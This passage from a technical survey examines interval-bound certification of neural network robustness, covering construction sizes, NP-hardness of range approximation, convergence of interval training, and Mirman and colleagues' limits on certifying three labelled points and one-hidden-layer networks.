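The guarantee for classifiers also holds for squashable activations, although the proof for more than two classes has a gap. The proof replaces every score except the highest with 0. The resulting function jumps wherever two classes tie for the highest score, but the theorem requires a continuous function. Wang and colleagues assume that ties never occur, but on a connected domain such as a cube, a continuous classifier can avoid ties only by predicting the same class everywhere. The gap can be fixed by approximating the leads instead, as in the previous section.

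### The cost of one bump

The new bump uses two copies of t per coordinate and one at the end, for a total of 2m + 1. Each copy needs two ReLUs in a ReLU network, so the bump needs 4m + 2. Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs for the 2020 bump, but Baader and colleagues' own formula gives 6m − 1.

The construction settles the disagreement. It clips 2m ramps with one ReLU each. Finding the smallest of 2m numbers takes 2m − 1 pairwise minimums, and each uses four ReLUs. One last ReLU removes negative values. The total is

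2m + 4(2m − 1) + 1 = 10m − 3,

so the higher count is right for the bump as defined. The lower figure allows only two ReLUs per minimum. That is possible if the network can pass x + y forward without an activation, because two of the four ReLUs do nothing except reproduce x + y. The interval bounds stay the same. Even against 6m − 1, the newer bump is cheaper from two dimensions upwards. With ten inputs, the three formulas give 97, 59 and 42.

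The newer construction also has a fixed depth. A complete ReLU network built this way has six layers of ReLUs for any number of inputs, whereas the tournament of minimums gets deeper as m grows.

### The size of the whole network

The cost of a bump grows only linearly with m. The number of bumps is what makes the networks large.

Suppose the domain is the unit cube [0, 1]^m and f has Lipschitz constant L, so its values at two points differ by at most L times the l∞ distance between the points. The maximum and minimum of f then differ by at most L, so ⌈2L/δ⌉ slices of height δ/2 are enough. A grid with M = ⌈2L/δ⌉ is fine enough because f changes by at most L/M ≤ δ/2 over one spacing.

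A grid box is fixed by choosing a lower and an upper grid line in each coordinate, which may coincide. There are M + 1 lines and therefore (M + 1)(M + 2)/2 choices per coordinate, so the cube contains

((M + 1)(M + 2)/2)^m

grid boxes. Each slice has at most one bump per grid box. For small δ the number of boxes is roughly (2L²/δ²)^m, so halving δ multiplies it by about 4^m, which is a million when m = 10.

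With L = 1 and δ = 0.2, there are ten slices, a grid spacing of 0.1 and 66 choices per coordinate. The number of possible bumps that the network contains depends on f. For f(x) = x₁, slice k has a bump on every grid box where x₁ is at least (k + 2)/10 throughout. Over all slices, that makes 165 choices for the first coordinate and 66 for each of the others. The table gives the number of ReLUs in the bumps, using 10m − 3 and 4m + 2 ReLUs per bump and the same grid for both. The clipping at the end of each slice adds only a few more.

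| Inputs m | Grid boxes | Bumps for f(x) = x₁ | ReLUs, Baader and colleagues | ReLUs, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 165 | 1,155 | 990 |
| 2 | 4,356 | 10,890 | 185,130 | 108,900 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The bump that uses fewer neurons reduces the neuron count by a factor of at most 2.5, which is small next to 66^m. With slices of height δ/3, the number of boxes would grow by a factor of about 2.25^m, or roughly 3,300 for ten inputs, which far outweighs that reduction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so even at this coarse δ the number of grid boxes would have 5,590 digits.

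An ordinary grid approximation, with one local function per grid point, also grows exponentially with the number of inputs m, but it needs only 11^m functions here, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for ten inputs. The interval construction needs more because it has a bump for every box that spans several cells as well as for the small boxes.

### What the counts prove about size

It is easy to confuse three claims about these networks:

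- The networks built in the proofs grow exponentially with the number of inputs.
- Every interval-certifiable approximation of the same function must be that large.
- A certifiable network must be larger than an ordinary network that approximates the same function equally well.

The proofs show only that the networks they construct grow exponentially. This gives an upper bound on the size required, but much smaller networks may also work.

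The function f(x) = x₁ is an extreme case. A network that outputs its first input computes f exactly, has exact interval bounds on every box and needs no ReLUs, yet both constructions use more than 10²⁰ for ten inputs. Nearly all of those are redundant. In slice k, the largest suitable box has x₁ running from (k + 2)/10 to 1 and every other coordinate from 0 to 1, and the bump on this box makes all the smaller ones unnecessary. Removing the smaller bumps leaves nine in total for any m, and the proof still holds. This pruning does not help with every function. If f has p separate peaks along each coordinate, it can have p^m peaks in the cube, and the construction needs a bump for each peak that is high enough.

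Showing that certifiable networks must be large would require a lower bound on the number of neurons, meaning a proof that no smaller network suffices. Neither Baader and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues prove such a bound, and the later impossibility results of Mirman and colleagues do not include one.

For some functions, a simple counting argument that doesn't involve intervals gives a lower bound on network size. Let L = 1 and δ = 0.02, and divide the cube into 12^m equal cells. In each cell, let f either be 0 or rise with slope 1 to a peak of height 1/24 at the centre. Any two different functions of this kind differ by 1/24 at the centre of some cell, which is more than 2δ, so no network can be within δ of both. The 2^(12^m) such functions therefore all need different networks. For m = 10, at least one of them needs a network whose description takes 12¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, as much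 as about two billion 32-bit weights.

Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable for some functions, at least when weights have limited precision. But the argument uses only the network's values at single points, so it applies equally whether or not the network is meant to be certified. The lower bound it gives is also far below the upper bound, since the grid in the proofs has about 10³⁷ boxes for ten inputs at this δ.

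The counts do not show whether certifiability requires extra neurons. It requires none for the descending ramp, where n₁ and n₂ have the same number of neurons and only n₂ has exact bounds. The closest proven limitation concerns depth. One hidden layer is enough for ordinary universal approximation, but Mirman and colleagues found sets of labelled points on a line that interval analysis cannot certify for any network with one hidden layer, however wide. A deeper network with few neurons might be certifiable on the same points, so this result is not a lower bound on the number of neurons. Work on ordinary approximation does not directly settle the question either. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025), for example, is about how narrow the layers of a universal approximator can be, not how many neurons it needs in total.

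The theorem's requirement is also stricter than a classifier needs, because certified accuracy depends only on the boxes around the data. A much smaller network can be enough to certify a finite dataset. Finding such a network is a separate problem, and Wang and colleagues proved that even estimating the range of a given network is computationally hard.

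## 2020–2022: why certifiable networks are hard to compute

These constructions are exponentially large, and Wang and colleagues proved that no method can produce small certifiable networks in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

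Their proof goes through a simpler task, range approximation. Take a network g with m inputs between 0 and 1 and one output between 0 and 1, and let l and u be its minimum and maximum over the whole cube [0, 1]^m. The task is to find two numbers a ≤ b with

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

This is the condition from the approximation theorem for a single box, and a and b may come from any method.

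Wang and colleagues proved that the task is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial, because a = b = 1/2 is a valid answer for every network. Many hard optimisation problems become easy when a rough answer is enough, but this one remains hard even with a tolerance of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### NP, coNP and Δ2

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on the worst formulas. But checking a proposed assignment is quick. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP.

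A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is checking whether a formula is true under all assignments, where a single counterexample proves the answer is "no". Checking robustness has the same form, because a single adversarial perturbation disproves it.

Wang and colleagues call range approximation "Δ2-intermediate". They define Δ2 as the class of questions that can be written both as "there is an x such that for all y ..." and as "for all y there is an x such that ...". This class contains NP and coNP. Range approximation is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP and lies within Δ2, provided the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have limited precision.

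Textbooks usually define Δ2 as the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions. Range approximation fits this definition too, so it is not much harder than NP. "Does some input give an output of at least 1/2?" is an NP question, and each answer halves the interval in which the maximum can lie. For δ = 0.01, a complete verifier can locate the maximum in six runs and the minimum in six more.

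### Turning a formula into a network

Let step(z) be 1 for z > 0 and 0 otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the logical operations become:

- NOT X: 1 − X
- X AND Y: step(X + Y − 1.5)
- X OR Y: step(X + Y − 0.5)

The formula "X AND NOT Y" becomes step(X + (1 − Y) − 1.5), which simplifies to step(X − Y − 0.5). The contradiction "X AND NOT X" becomes step(X + (1 − X) − 1.5), which simplifies to step(−0.5).

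| X | Y | Network for X AND NOT Y | Network for X AND NOT X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | step(−0.5) = 0 | step(−0.5) = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | step(−1.5) = 0 | step(−0.5) = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | step(0.5) = 1 | step(−0.5) = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | step(−0.5) = 0 | step(−0.5) = 0 |

The first network has a maximum of 1, so its formula is satisfiable, while the second has a maximum of 0, so its formula is unsatisfiable. Interval analysis cannot distinguish them, because on the second network it computes [0, 1] + [0, 1] − 1.5 = [−1.5, 0.5], which gives an upper bound of 1 after the step. As with x − x, the error arises because interval analysis treats the two terms as independent.

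A real network also accepts fractions, which can make the simple gates give wrong outputs. No assignment satisfies "(X OR Y) AND NOT X AND NOT Y", but the network outputs 1 at X = Y = 0.4. The OR gate gives step(0.3) = 1, and each AND gate then gives step(1 + 0.6 − 1.5) = 1.

Wang and colleagues repair this for formulas in a standard form called 3SAT, in which k clauses all have to be true and each clause is an OR of three literals (variables or negated variables). They build the network from stretched and shifted copies of the activation:

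- The first copy maps a literal's value to between 0.5 and 0.6 if the value is at least 0.7, and to between −0.2 and −0.1 if it is at most 0.6.
- The second copy receives the sum for one clause. A single true literal makes this sum at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the copy then returns between 1/(2k) and 1/k. If all three literals are at most 0.6, the sum is negative and the copy returns −1 or less.
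- The last copy receives the sum over all clauses. It returns more than 1/2 + δ if this sum is at least 1/2, and less than 1/2 − δ if it is at most 0.

A satisfying assignment gives each of the k clauses a value of at least 1/(2k). These values add up to at least 1/2, so the maximum output exceeds 1/2 + δ. A failed clause contributes −1, and the other k − 1 clauses cannot offset this. A variable and its negation add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.6. At X = Y = 0.4, for instance, no literal exceeds 0.6, and every clause fails. If any input gave an output above 1/2 − δ, rounding each coordinate to 1 if it is at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise would give a satisfying assignment. The maximum output for an unsatisfiable formula is therefore at most 1/2 − δ.

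The network needs about four of these copies per clause, so it is quick to build. For coNP, Wang and colleagues use a similar network whose minimum is high exactly when every assignment makes the formula true.

The later paper *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) simplifies the encoding, using a single hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. On 18 random formulas with four to seven variables, a mixed-integer solver found the predicted maximum every time, up to rounding error.

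### From certifiable copies to satisfiability

Suppose someone had a fast general converter, which takes any network and a tolerance δ and returns a δ-interval approximation of it. The converter would also solve 3SAT:

1. Encode the formula as a network g with the gates above and δ = 1/4. The maximum of g is above 3/4 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/4 if it is not.
2. Convert g into a network n that is a 1/4-interval approximation of it.
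3. Run interval analysis once on n, with the whole cube [0, 1]^m as the input box. The result is an interval [a, b].
4. Since b is within 1/4 of the maximum of g, the formula is satisfiable exactly when b > 1/2.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are fast unless n is so large that interval analysis takes too long. A polynomial-time converter cannot produce an n that large, because it would not have time to output it. With such a converter, all four steps would take polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

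This argument applies to any proof method that runs quickly and always gives bounds within δ, so replacing intervals with a tighter relaxation does not avoid the problem. The result is therefore poor evidence that intervals in particular limit certified accuracy.

### Small networks can be hard to find

A certifiable network can be hard to find even when it is small. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the outputs of g all lie between 0 and 1/4. The constant 0 is then a 1/4-interval approximation of g with exact bounds and no neurons. This network is easy to write down, but knowing that it approximates g this closely amounts to knowing that the formula is unsatisfiable.

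The theorem of Wang and colleagues therefore limits the speed of conversion but gives no lower bound on size. A variation on their argument does give one, under a stronger assumption. Let G be a network with two groups of inputs, where the first encodes a 3SAT formula as a string of zeros and ones and the second holds an assignment. G outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, with the same protection against fractions as before. A polynomial number of neurons is enough for this. If we take a 1/4-interval approximation of G, fix the first group of inputs to some formula and let the second range over the whole cube, a single interval pass decides whether that formula is satisfiable. The same network works for every formula of that length.

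If such approximations always had polynomial size, counting the digits of their weights, then satisfiability would have polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely as well. If they are right, some functions need far larger networks when the interval bounds must be good on every box than when only the values matter. The argument does not cover classifiers, which need good bounds only on boxes around images.

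### Worst cases and real networks

The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and trained networks may be easier. The difficulty requires nonlinear activations. If every activation is the identity, the problem reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, and linear programmes are solvable in polynomial time.

Other restrictions don't make the problem much easier. According to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), deciding whether an l∞ attack on a ReLU classifier exists is NP-complete, so the problem is hard even without having to bound the output over the whole cube. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard.

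In October 2026, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still open. Their encoding stores a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Such networks have to be extremely steep, because if a one-input network had a moderate Lipschitz constant L, evaluating it at points 2δ/L apart would give its maximum to within δ.

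Exact verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are not perfectly aligned. Soltanalian added random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network after this noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

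Certified accuracy depends more on which boxes the new network has to cover. Wang and colleagues conclude that building a provably robust network is hard "even if we have a robust network to start with". This is true if the new network has to match the original on every box, but conversion is easy for a finite list of images on which the original is known to be robust. The new network needs one bump on the box around each image, and each class's score is the sum of the bumps for the images that the original assigns to that class. If there is a gap between boxes with different labels, interval analysis certifies every image on the list. At 4m + 2 ReLUs per bump, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 6 × 10⁸ ReLUs. But all the scores are 0 away from the listed boxes, so the network cannot classify new images, and matching the original on those is the hard part of conversion.

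The theorem does not apply directly to training, which does not start from a network to copy. A worst-case theorem about training would also have little bearing on practice, because people routinely train accurate ReLU networks even though training them is ∃R-complete, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) recalls. ∃R-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

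### When interval training provably succeeds

In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (ICLR 2022), Wang, Shi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, interval training ends with a certificate for every training example. They study a two-class ReLU classifier with one hidden layer. The weights start at random, and only the hidden layer learns. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also assumes that no allowed perturbation can turn one training input into a multiple of another.

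If the hidden layer is wide enough and ε is small enough, the certified error on the training data reaches zero with high probability. In a very wide network, each neuron's weights have to move only slightly to change the output, so most neurons stay active or inactive as they were at the start. Training then behaves almost like a linear problem, and the loss falls exponentially.

Similar theorems for ordinary training require only enough width. Width alone is not enough for interval training, because it also makes the starting bounds worse. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, and the random weights that the theorem assumes, the absolute weights of a hidden neuron add up to about 626, so ε = 0.04 gives its interval a radius of 25. The lower bound on the correct class's lead then starts near −1,800 with 20,000 hidden neurons and near −3,500 with 80,000. The initial loss grows with the square root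 of the width, and so does the loss reduction that the proof can guarantee. Extra width helps only if ε is small enough for the guaranteed reduction to grow faster than the initial loss.

These conditions are far from practice. The largest permitted ε shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the number of examples and the 2.5th power of the number of inputs. For 10,000 MNIST images, this puts ε below 10⁻¹⁹, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the data and the desired probability of success, while a single brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. With ε this small, interval bounds hardly differ from the network's output, and certified training is almost the same as ordinary training. Even at ε = 0, the required width grows with the eighth power of the number of examples and the cube of the number of inputs, which gives about 5 × 10⁴⁰ neurons by the same rough estimate. The guarantee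 also covers only the training examples, so it gives no certified accuracy on new images.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained such networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted on their graphics card. At larger ε it rose to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect this limit of their theorem reflects a real weakness of interval training, but their experiments kept ε fixed, while most practitioners raise it gradually from 0. Gowal and colleagues had already certified most MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 with interval bounds alone, so the failure at 0.04 came from the network and the training method.

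## 2021–2022: three labelled points that no network certifies completely

The universal approximation theorem for interval bounds holds for every tolerance δ > 0, but not for δ = 0. Mirman and colleagues showed in 2021 that this exception matters even when classifying three labelled points on a line. Robust classifiers for these points are easy to write down, but no ReLU network has interval bounds tight enough to certify all three points at every radius where a classifier can be robust.

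The 2021 paper proves one limit for ReLU networks of any size and shape, using boxes that grow until they almost touch, and another for networks with only one hidden layer, using boxes that stay well apart. Mirman, Baader and Vechev revised the paper for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where it appeared in 2022 as *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*. They present the limit for all networks as their fundamental result and no longer mention the one-hidden-layer theorem in the abstract. Baader evidently still stood by that theorem two years later, since he lists a one-hidden-layer limit among the results of his doctoral thesis, *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks*.

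### Three points on a line

The points are −2, 0 and 2, labelled −, + and −. A network f with one output classifies a point by the sign of that output. Interval analysis certifies a point x at radius ε if f#([x − ε, x + ε]) lies entirely on the correct side of 0.

Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so at a radius above 1 their boxes overlap and no classifier can be right throughout both. The function 1 − |x| is a robust classifier at any radius below 1, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that interval. From here on, α is the radius divided by half the distance between differently labelled points. For these points that half-distance is 1, so α equals the radius.

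Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable if interval analysis certifies every point at every α below 1. They prove that no ReLU network is completely provable for these three points. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

The network f(x) = x certifies two points, −1 (labelled −) and 1 (labelled +), at every radius below 1. A third point makes the task harder because the output has to rise and then fall again.

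Suppose some network f certified all three points at every radius below 1. The certificates around 0 would imply that f is positive between −1 and 1, and those around −2 that f is negative between −3 and −1. Since f is continuous, f(−1) = 0, and the same argument on the other side gives f(1) = 0.

The paper's main result, the non-invertibility theorem, now applies. If a ReLU network takes the same value at −1 and 1, then its interval output on some [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 contains that value. Here the value is 0, so f#([a, b]) contains 0. Let r be the larger of |a| and |b|. Then r < 1 and [−r, r] contains [a, b]. Enlarging a box never removes values from its interval output, so f#([−r, r]) also contains 0. Interval analysis therefore fails to certify the middle point at radius r, which contradicts the assumption.

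The network's true output is positive throughout [−r, r], so the interval contains 0 only because the bounds are loose. Rewriting the network with better weights solved this problem for the descending ramp in the first example of this kind. It does not help here, because the theorem applies to every ReLU network that computes the same function.

The limit also applies to inputs with many coordinates. For example, no classifier can be completely provable for a grey image labelled + and two images labelled −, one with every pixel 2 units darker and the other with every pixel 2 units lighter. Adding the same number x to every pixel of the grey image turns any image classifier into a network with one input, x. The interval [x − ε, x + ε] then becomes the l∞ ball of radius ε around the corresponding image. A completely provable classifier for the three images would therefore give a completely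 provable network for the three points, which cannot exist.

### Why equal outputs make the bounds loose

The general theorem applies to any ReLU network f that equals a constant c on a non-empty, closed and bounded set N of inputs. If H is the smallest box that contains N, then some box M strictly inside H has an interval output f#(M) that contains c.

"Strictly inside" means that M lies within H and touches neither end of it in every coordinate where H has some width. In a coordinate where H has no width, M has the same single value as H. Mirman and colleagues need this second rule because some neurons may be constant on the whole of N, usually because a ReLU stays at 0.

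The proof breaks a network down into elementary operations: copying a number, multiplying it by a constant, adding two numbers, outputting a constant and applying a ReLU. Larger networks are built by running smaller ones side by side or one after another. Copying is the only elementary operation where interval analysis loses information, for the same reason as in the x − x example.

The induction starts with the elementary operations, where M can always be a single point:

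- Copying, or multiplying by a non-zero constant, never gives two different inputs the same output. N is therefore a single point, and M is that point.
- A constant has the same output everywhere, so M can be the centre of H.
- ReLU gives different inputs the same output only if that output is 0 and the inputs are at most 0. The midpoint of H is then also at most 0, so M can be that midpoint.
- Addition gives the output c to every pair of numbers that add up to c. In such a set the smallest first number goes with the largest second number, and the reverse. The coordinates of the centre of H therefore also add up to c, and M can be that centre.

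For two networks side by side, the theorem gives a box for each, and the two boxes together form M.

The proof is harder when f is a composition of two networks, f(x) = g(h(x)). Since f equals c on N, g equals c on the set h(N) of intermediate values. The network g has fewer operations than f, so by induction there is a box M′ strictly inside the smallest box around h(N) such that g#(M′) contains c. M′ is a box of intermediate values, but the theorem requires a box of inputs.

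Mirman and colleagues close this gap with a lemma. For every box M′ strictly inside the smallest box around h(N), there is a box M strictly inside H such that h#(M) contains M′. Running M through both networks then gives g#(h#(M)), which contains g#(M′) and therefore c.

The proof of the lemma works backwards through the operations and constructs a slightly smaller input box for each. If two numbers each range over [0, 1] and the required interval for their sum is [0.2, 1.8], then [0.1, 0.9] for each number is enough. If a number is copied and each copy has its own required interval, the smallest interval containing both is enough, and it does not reach the ends of the number's range because neither required interval does. For a ReLU with some positive outputs, a required interval of positive numbers can be used unchanged as the input interval.

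### The theorem at work on 1 − |x|

The simplest ReLU network for the three points is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network computes 1 − |x|, so it is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. The two hidden neurons have the values (0, 1) at −1 and (1, 0) at 1, and the output is 0 at both points.

The smallest box around these two states is the unit square. Its centre is (1/2, 1/2), which also gives the output 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. No input produces this state, because at least one of the two neurons is always 0. The lemma now requires an input box whose interval output for the hidden layer contains this state. The first neuron reaches 1/2 at x = 1/2 and the second at x = −1/2, so the box must contain both points. The box [−1/2, 1/2] is large enough and lies strictly inside [−1, 1].

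Direct calculation gives the same result. On [−ε, ε] both hidden neurons have the interval [0, ε], so the output interval is [1 − 2ε, 1], while the true range is [1 − ε, 1]. Interval analysis therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below 1/2, although the network is robust there for all radii below 1. It certifies the outer points for all radii below 1. Around −2, for example, the first neuron is 0 and the second has the interval [2 − ε, 2 + ε], so the output interval is [−1 − ε, −1 + ε], which is negative when ε is below 1.

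Taken literally, the abstract of the 2022 version by Mirman and colleagues is too broad in saying that interval analysis cannot be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. ReLU is not invertible, since it maps every negative number to 0, yet interval analysis is exact on it. The theorem guarantees loose bounds only if f does not take the value c anywhere in the box M. For a continuous function of one variable, this happens when the function leaves a value and later returns to it. For example, |x| equals 1 at −1 and 1 but stays below 1 between them, so no ReLU network that computes |x| can have exact interval bounds on every box. |x| is thus an example of the limitation that Baader and colleagues recall, which affects some, but not all, convex piecewise linear functions of one variable.

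### No radius below 1 defeats every network

The three-point limit is easy to misread as a claim that interval analysis cannot certify these points at, say, α = 0.9. Two statements with different orders of quantifiers are both true:

- For every ReLU network there is a radius below 1 at which interval analysis fails to certify at least one of the three points.
- For every radius below 1 there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis certifies all three points at that radius.

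The radius in the first statement depends on the network. A network with three ReLUs proves the second statement. For a given α below 1, let k = 1/(1 − α) and

φ(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − k(x + 1)) − ReLU(1 − k(1 − x))).

The classifier is 2φ − 1. The first inner ReLU is 0 for x ≥ −α and at least 1 for x ≤ −1, and the second is its mirror image. So φ equals 1 on [−α, α] and 0 outside (−1, 1), and it is linear on [−1, −α] and [α, 1].

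For α = 0.9, k is 10 and the three boxes are [−2.9, −1.1], [−0.9, 0.9] and [1.1, 2.9]. Interval analysis gives:

| Quantity | Around −2 | Around 0 | Around 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inner ReLU | [2, 20] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Second inner ReLU | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [2, 20] |
| φ | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| Output 2φ − 1 | [−1, −1] | [1, 1] | [−1, −1] |

The bounds are exact on all three boxes, because each inner ReLU is either 0 on the whole box or large enough that the outer ReLU outputs 0. The input x still enters the network twice, but on these boxes the dependence between the two copies does not affect the output.

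Certification of this network must fail at some radius above α. On a middle box [−r, r] with r between α and 1, interval analysis gives both inner ReLUs the interval [0, s], where s = (r − α)/(1 − α). The resulting lower bound on the output is 1 − 4s, while the true minimum is 1 − 2s. For α = 0.9, certification therefore fails from r = 0.925 onward. The network itself stops being robust at r = 0.95, because its output reaches 0 at ±0.95.

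Halving the weights on the two inner ReLUs gives a better network. Its output is 0 only at the inputs −1 and 1, so it is robust at every radius below 1, and interval analysis certifies both outer points at all of these radii. At the middle point, interval analysis now gives a lower bound of 1 − 2s, while the true minimum is 1 − s. This table compares the radii up to which each version is certified and robust at the middle point.

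| α | k | 2φ − 1 certified below | 2φ − 1 robust below | Halved weights, certified below | Halved weights, robust below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.9925 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |

Increasing k moves the point of failure closer to 1 but never removes it. The number of neurons stays at three, but the weights grow without limit as α approaches 1.

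The 2020 theorem is consistent with this. For a fixed α below 1, a continuous target can equal 1 on the middle box and −1 on the outer boxes, and slope between these values in the gaps. Any δ-interval approximation of this target with δ = 1/2 certifies all three points at radius α. The gaps have width 2(1 − α), so the target gets steeper as α grows, and the general construction needs a finer grid.

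If one target must work for all radii below 1, no gaps remain between the boxes, so the target must be 0 at −1 and 1. Its minimum on [−r, r] then shrinks to 0 as r approaches 1. A δ-interval approximation is guaranteed to certify the box [−r, r] only if δ is below that minimum. No positive δ is below the minimum for every r, so each radius has its own δ and its own network.

The same reasoning applies to any finite dataset, in any number of dimensions, as long as boxes with different labels stay a positive distance apart. Researchers report certified accuracy at one fixed radius, so the three-point limit alone does not lower the highest certified accuracy possible on such data. Mirman and colleagues nevertheless offer it as an explanation of the accuracy gap.

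### The limit for one hidden layer

The second theorem in the 2021 paper uses a fixed radius α, which makes it look closer to practice. The dataset consists of points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −, +, −, +. Mirman and colleagues call these points flips. The network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point, matching its label, and interval analysis must certify each point at radius α.

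No ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, whatever its width. That threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

One hidden layer is always enough if interval analysis doesn't have to prove the result. For any finite set of distinct points on a line, Mirman and colleagues put a tent of height 1 on each point, give it the sign of the point's label and add the tents up. Each tent falls to 0 at a distance equal to the smallest gap between any two points. At less than half that distance from a point, its own tent is higher than its neighbour's, so the sum has the correct sign. Each tent takes three ReLUs, and the ReLUs for all the tents fit in one layer.

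For the points −2, 0 and 2, the tents combine into

f(x) = −½·ReLU(x + 4) + 3/2·ReLU(x + 2) − 2·ReLU(x) + 3/2·ReLU(x − 2) − ½·ReLU(x − 4).

This function is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. The interval bounds that matter for a certificate at radius r are much worse, and they get worse from left to right:

| Point | Label | Critical bound | Certified for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
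| −2 | − | upper bound, −1 + 2r | 1/2 |
| 0 | + | lower bound, 1 − 4r | 1/4 |
| 2 | − | upper bound, −1 + 11r/2 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |

The decline occurs because every turn in the output adds to the interval width at all later points. Each neuron in this network is 0 up to its own bend and keeps rising after it. To make the output turn, the network adds a neuron with the opposite sign and enough weight to cancel the earlier slope. The slopes cancel in the output, but their absolute values add up in the interval width.

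Some neurons could instead rise as x falls. These add no width at the right end of the row, but they add width at the left end. Mirman and colleagues prove that imprecision must accumulate at one end or the other.

Let P be the sum of all neurons with a positive output weight. The slope of P never decreases from left to right, and the slope of the remaining neurons' sum never increases. At a point labelled − inside the row, the output first falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 and then rises back to 1, so its slope must change from −1 or less to 1 or more. Only P's slope can increase, so it must rise by at least 2 around every such point.

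Suppose the row has n points labelled −. Between the first and the last of them, the slope of P rises by at least 2(n − 2). The slope of P at any point is the total slope of its active right-facing neurons minus the total absolute slope of its active left-facing ones. So at one of these two end points, the absolute slopes of the active neurons in P add up to at least n − 2.

For a box of radius α around that end point, interval analysis computes the upper bound with every active neuron in P at its highest value, which adds at least α(n − 2) to the output at the centre. That output is −1, so the upper bound is at least −1 + α(n − 2). A certificate requires a negative upper bound, so n − 2 must be less than 1/α.

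At α = 0.5, this rules out four points labelled −, and therefore a row of seven points that begins and ends with −. At α = 0.1, it rules out a row of 23. The published counts, nine and 25, are slightly larger because the original proof is looser.

### How much depends on outputs of exactly −1 and 1

The count uses the requirement that the output is −1 or 1 at every point. A classifier does not need this, since only the sign of its output matters. Without the requirement, the limit disappears. Take the network

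f(x) = −ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 2.5) − 12·ReLU(x − 4.5) + 36·ReLU(x − 6.5),

which has one hidden layer. For α = 0.5, it gives:

| Point | Label | Output at the point | Interval at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | − | −1 | [−1.5, −0.5] |
| 4 | + | 3 | [0.5, 5.5] |
| 6 | − | −9 | [−17.5, −0.5] |
| 8 | + | 27 | [0.5, 53.5] |

Interval analysis certifies all four points. The pattern extends to a row of any length if each new neuron has −3 times the output weight of the previous one and bends at the right edge of the next box. The intervals still get wider from left to right, but the outputs grow just as fast, and every interval stays 0.5 away from zero.

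A similar network exists for every α below 1, but its outputs must grow in magnitude by a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α) from each point to the next. This factor is 3 for α = 0.5 and 19 for α = 0.9. With nine points at α = 0.5, the last output is −6,561. Such a network is hardly practical, but it is a certified classifier with one hidden layer on points that the theorem seems to rule out. Mirman and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they conclude that a network with one hidden layer cannot provably classify simple datasets.

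A limit remains for networks with bounded outputs. If the size of the output at each point must lie between 1 and H, the same count gives n − 2 < H/α. For a fixed H, no width is enough when the row is long enough.

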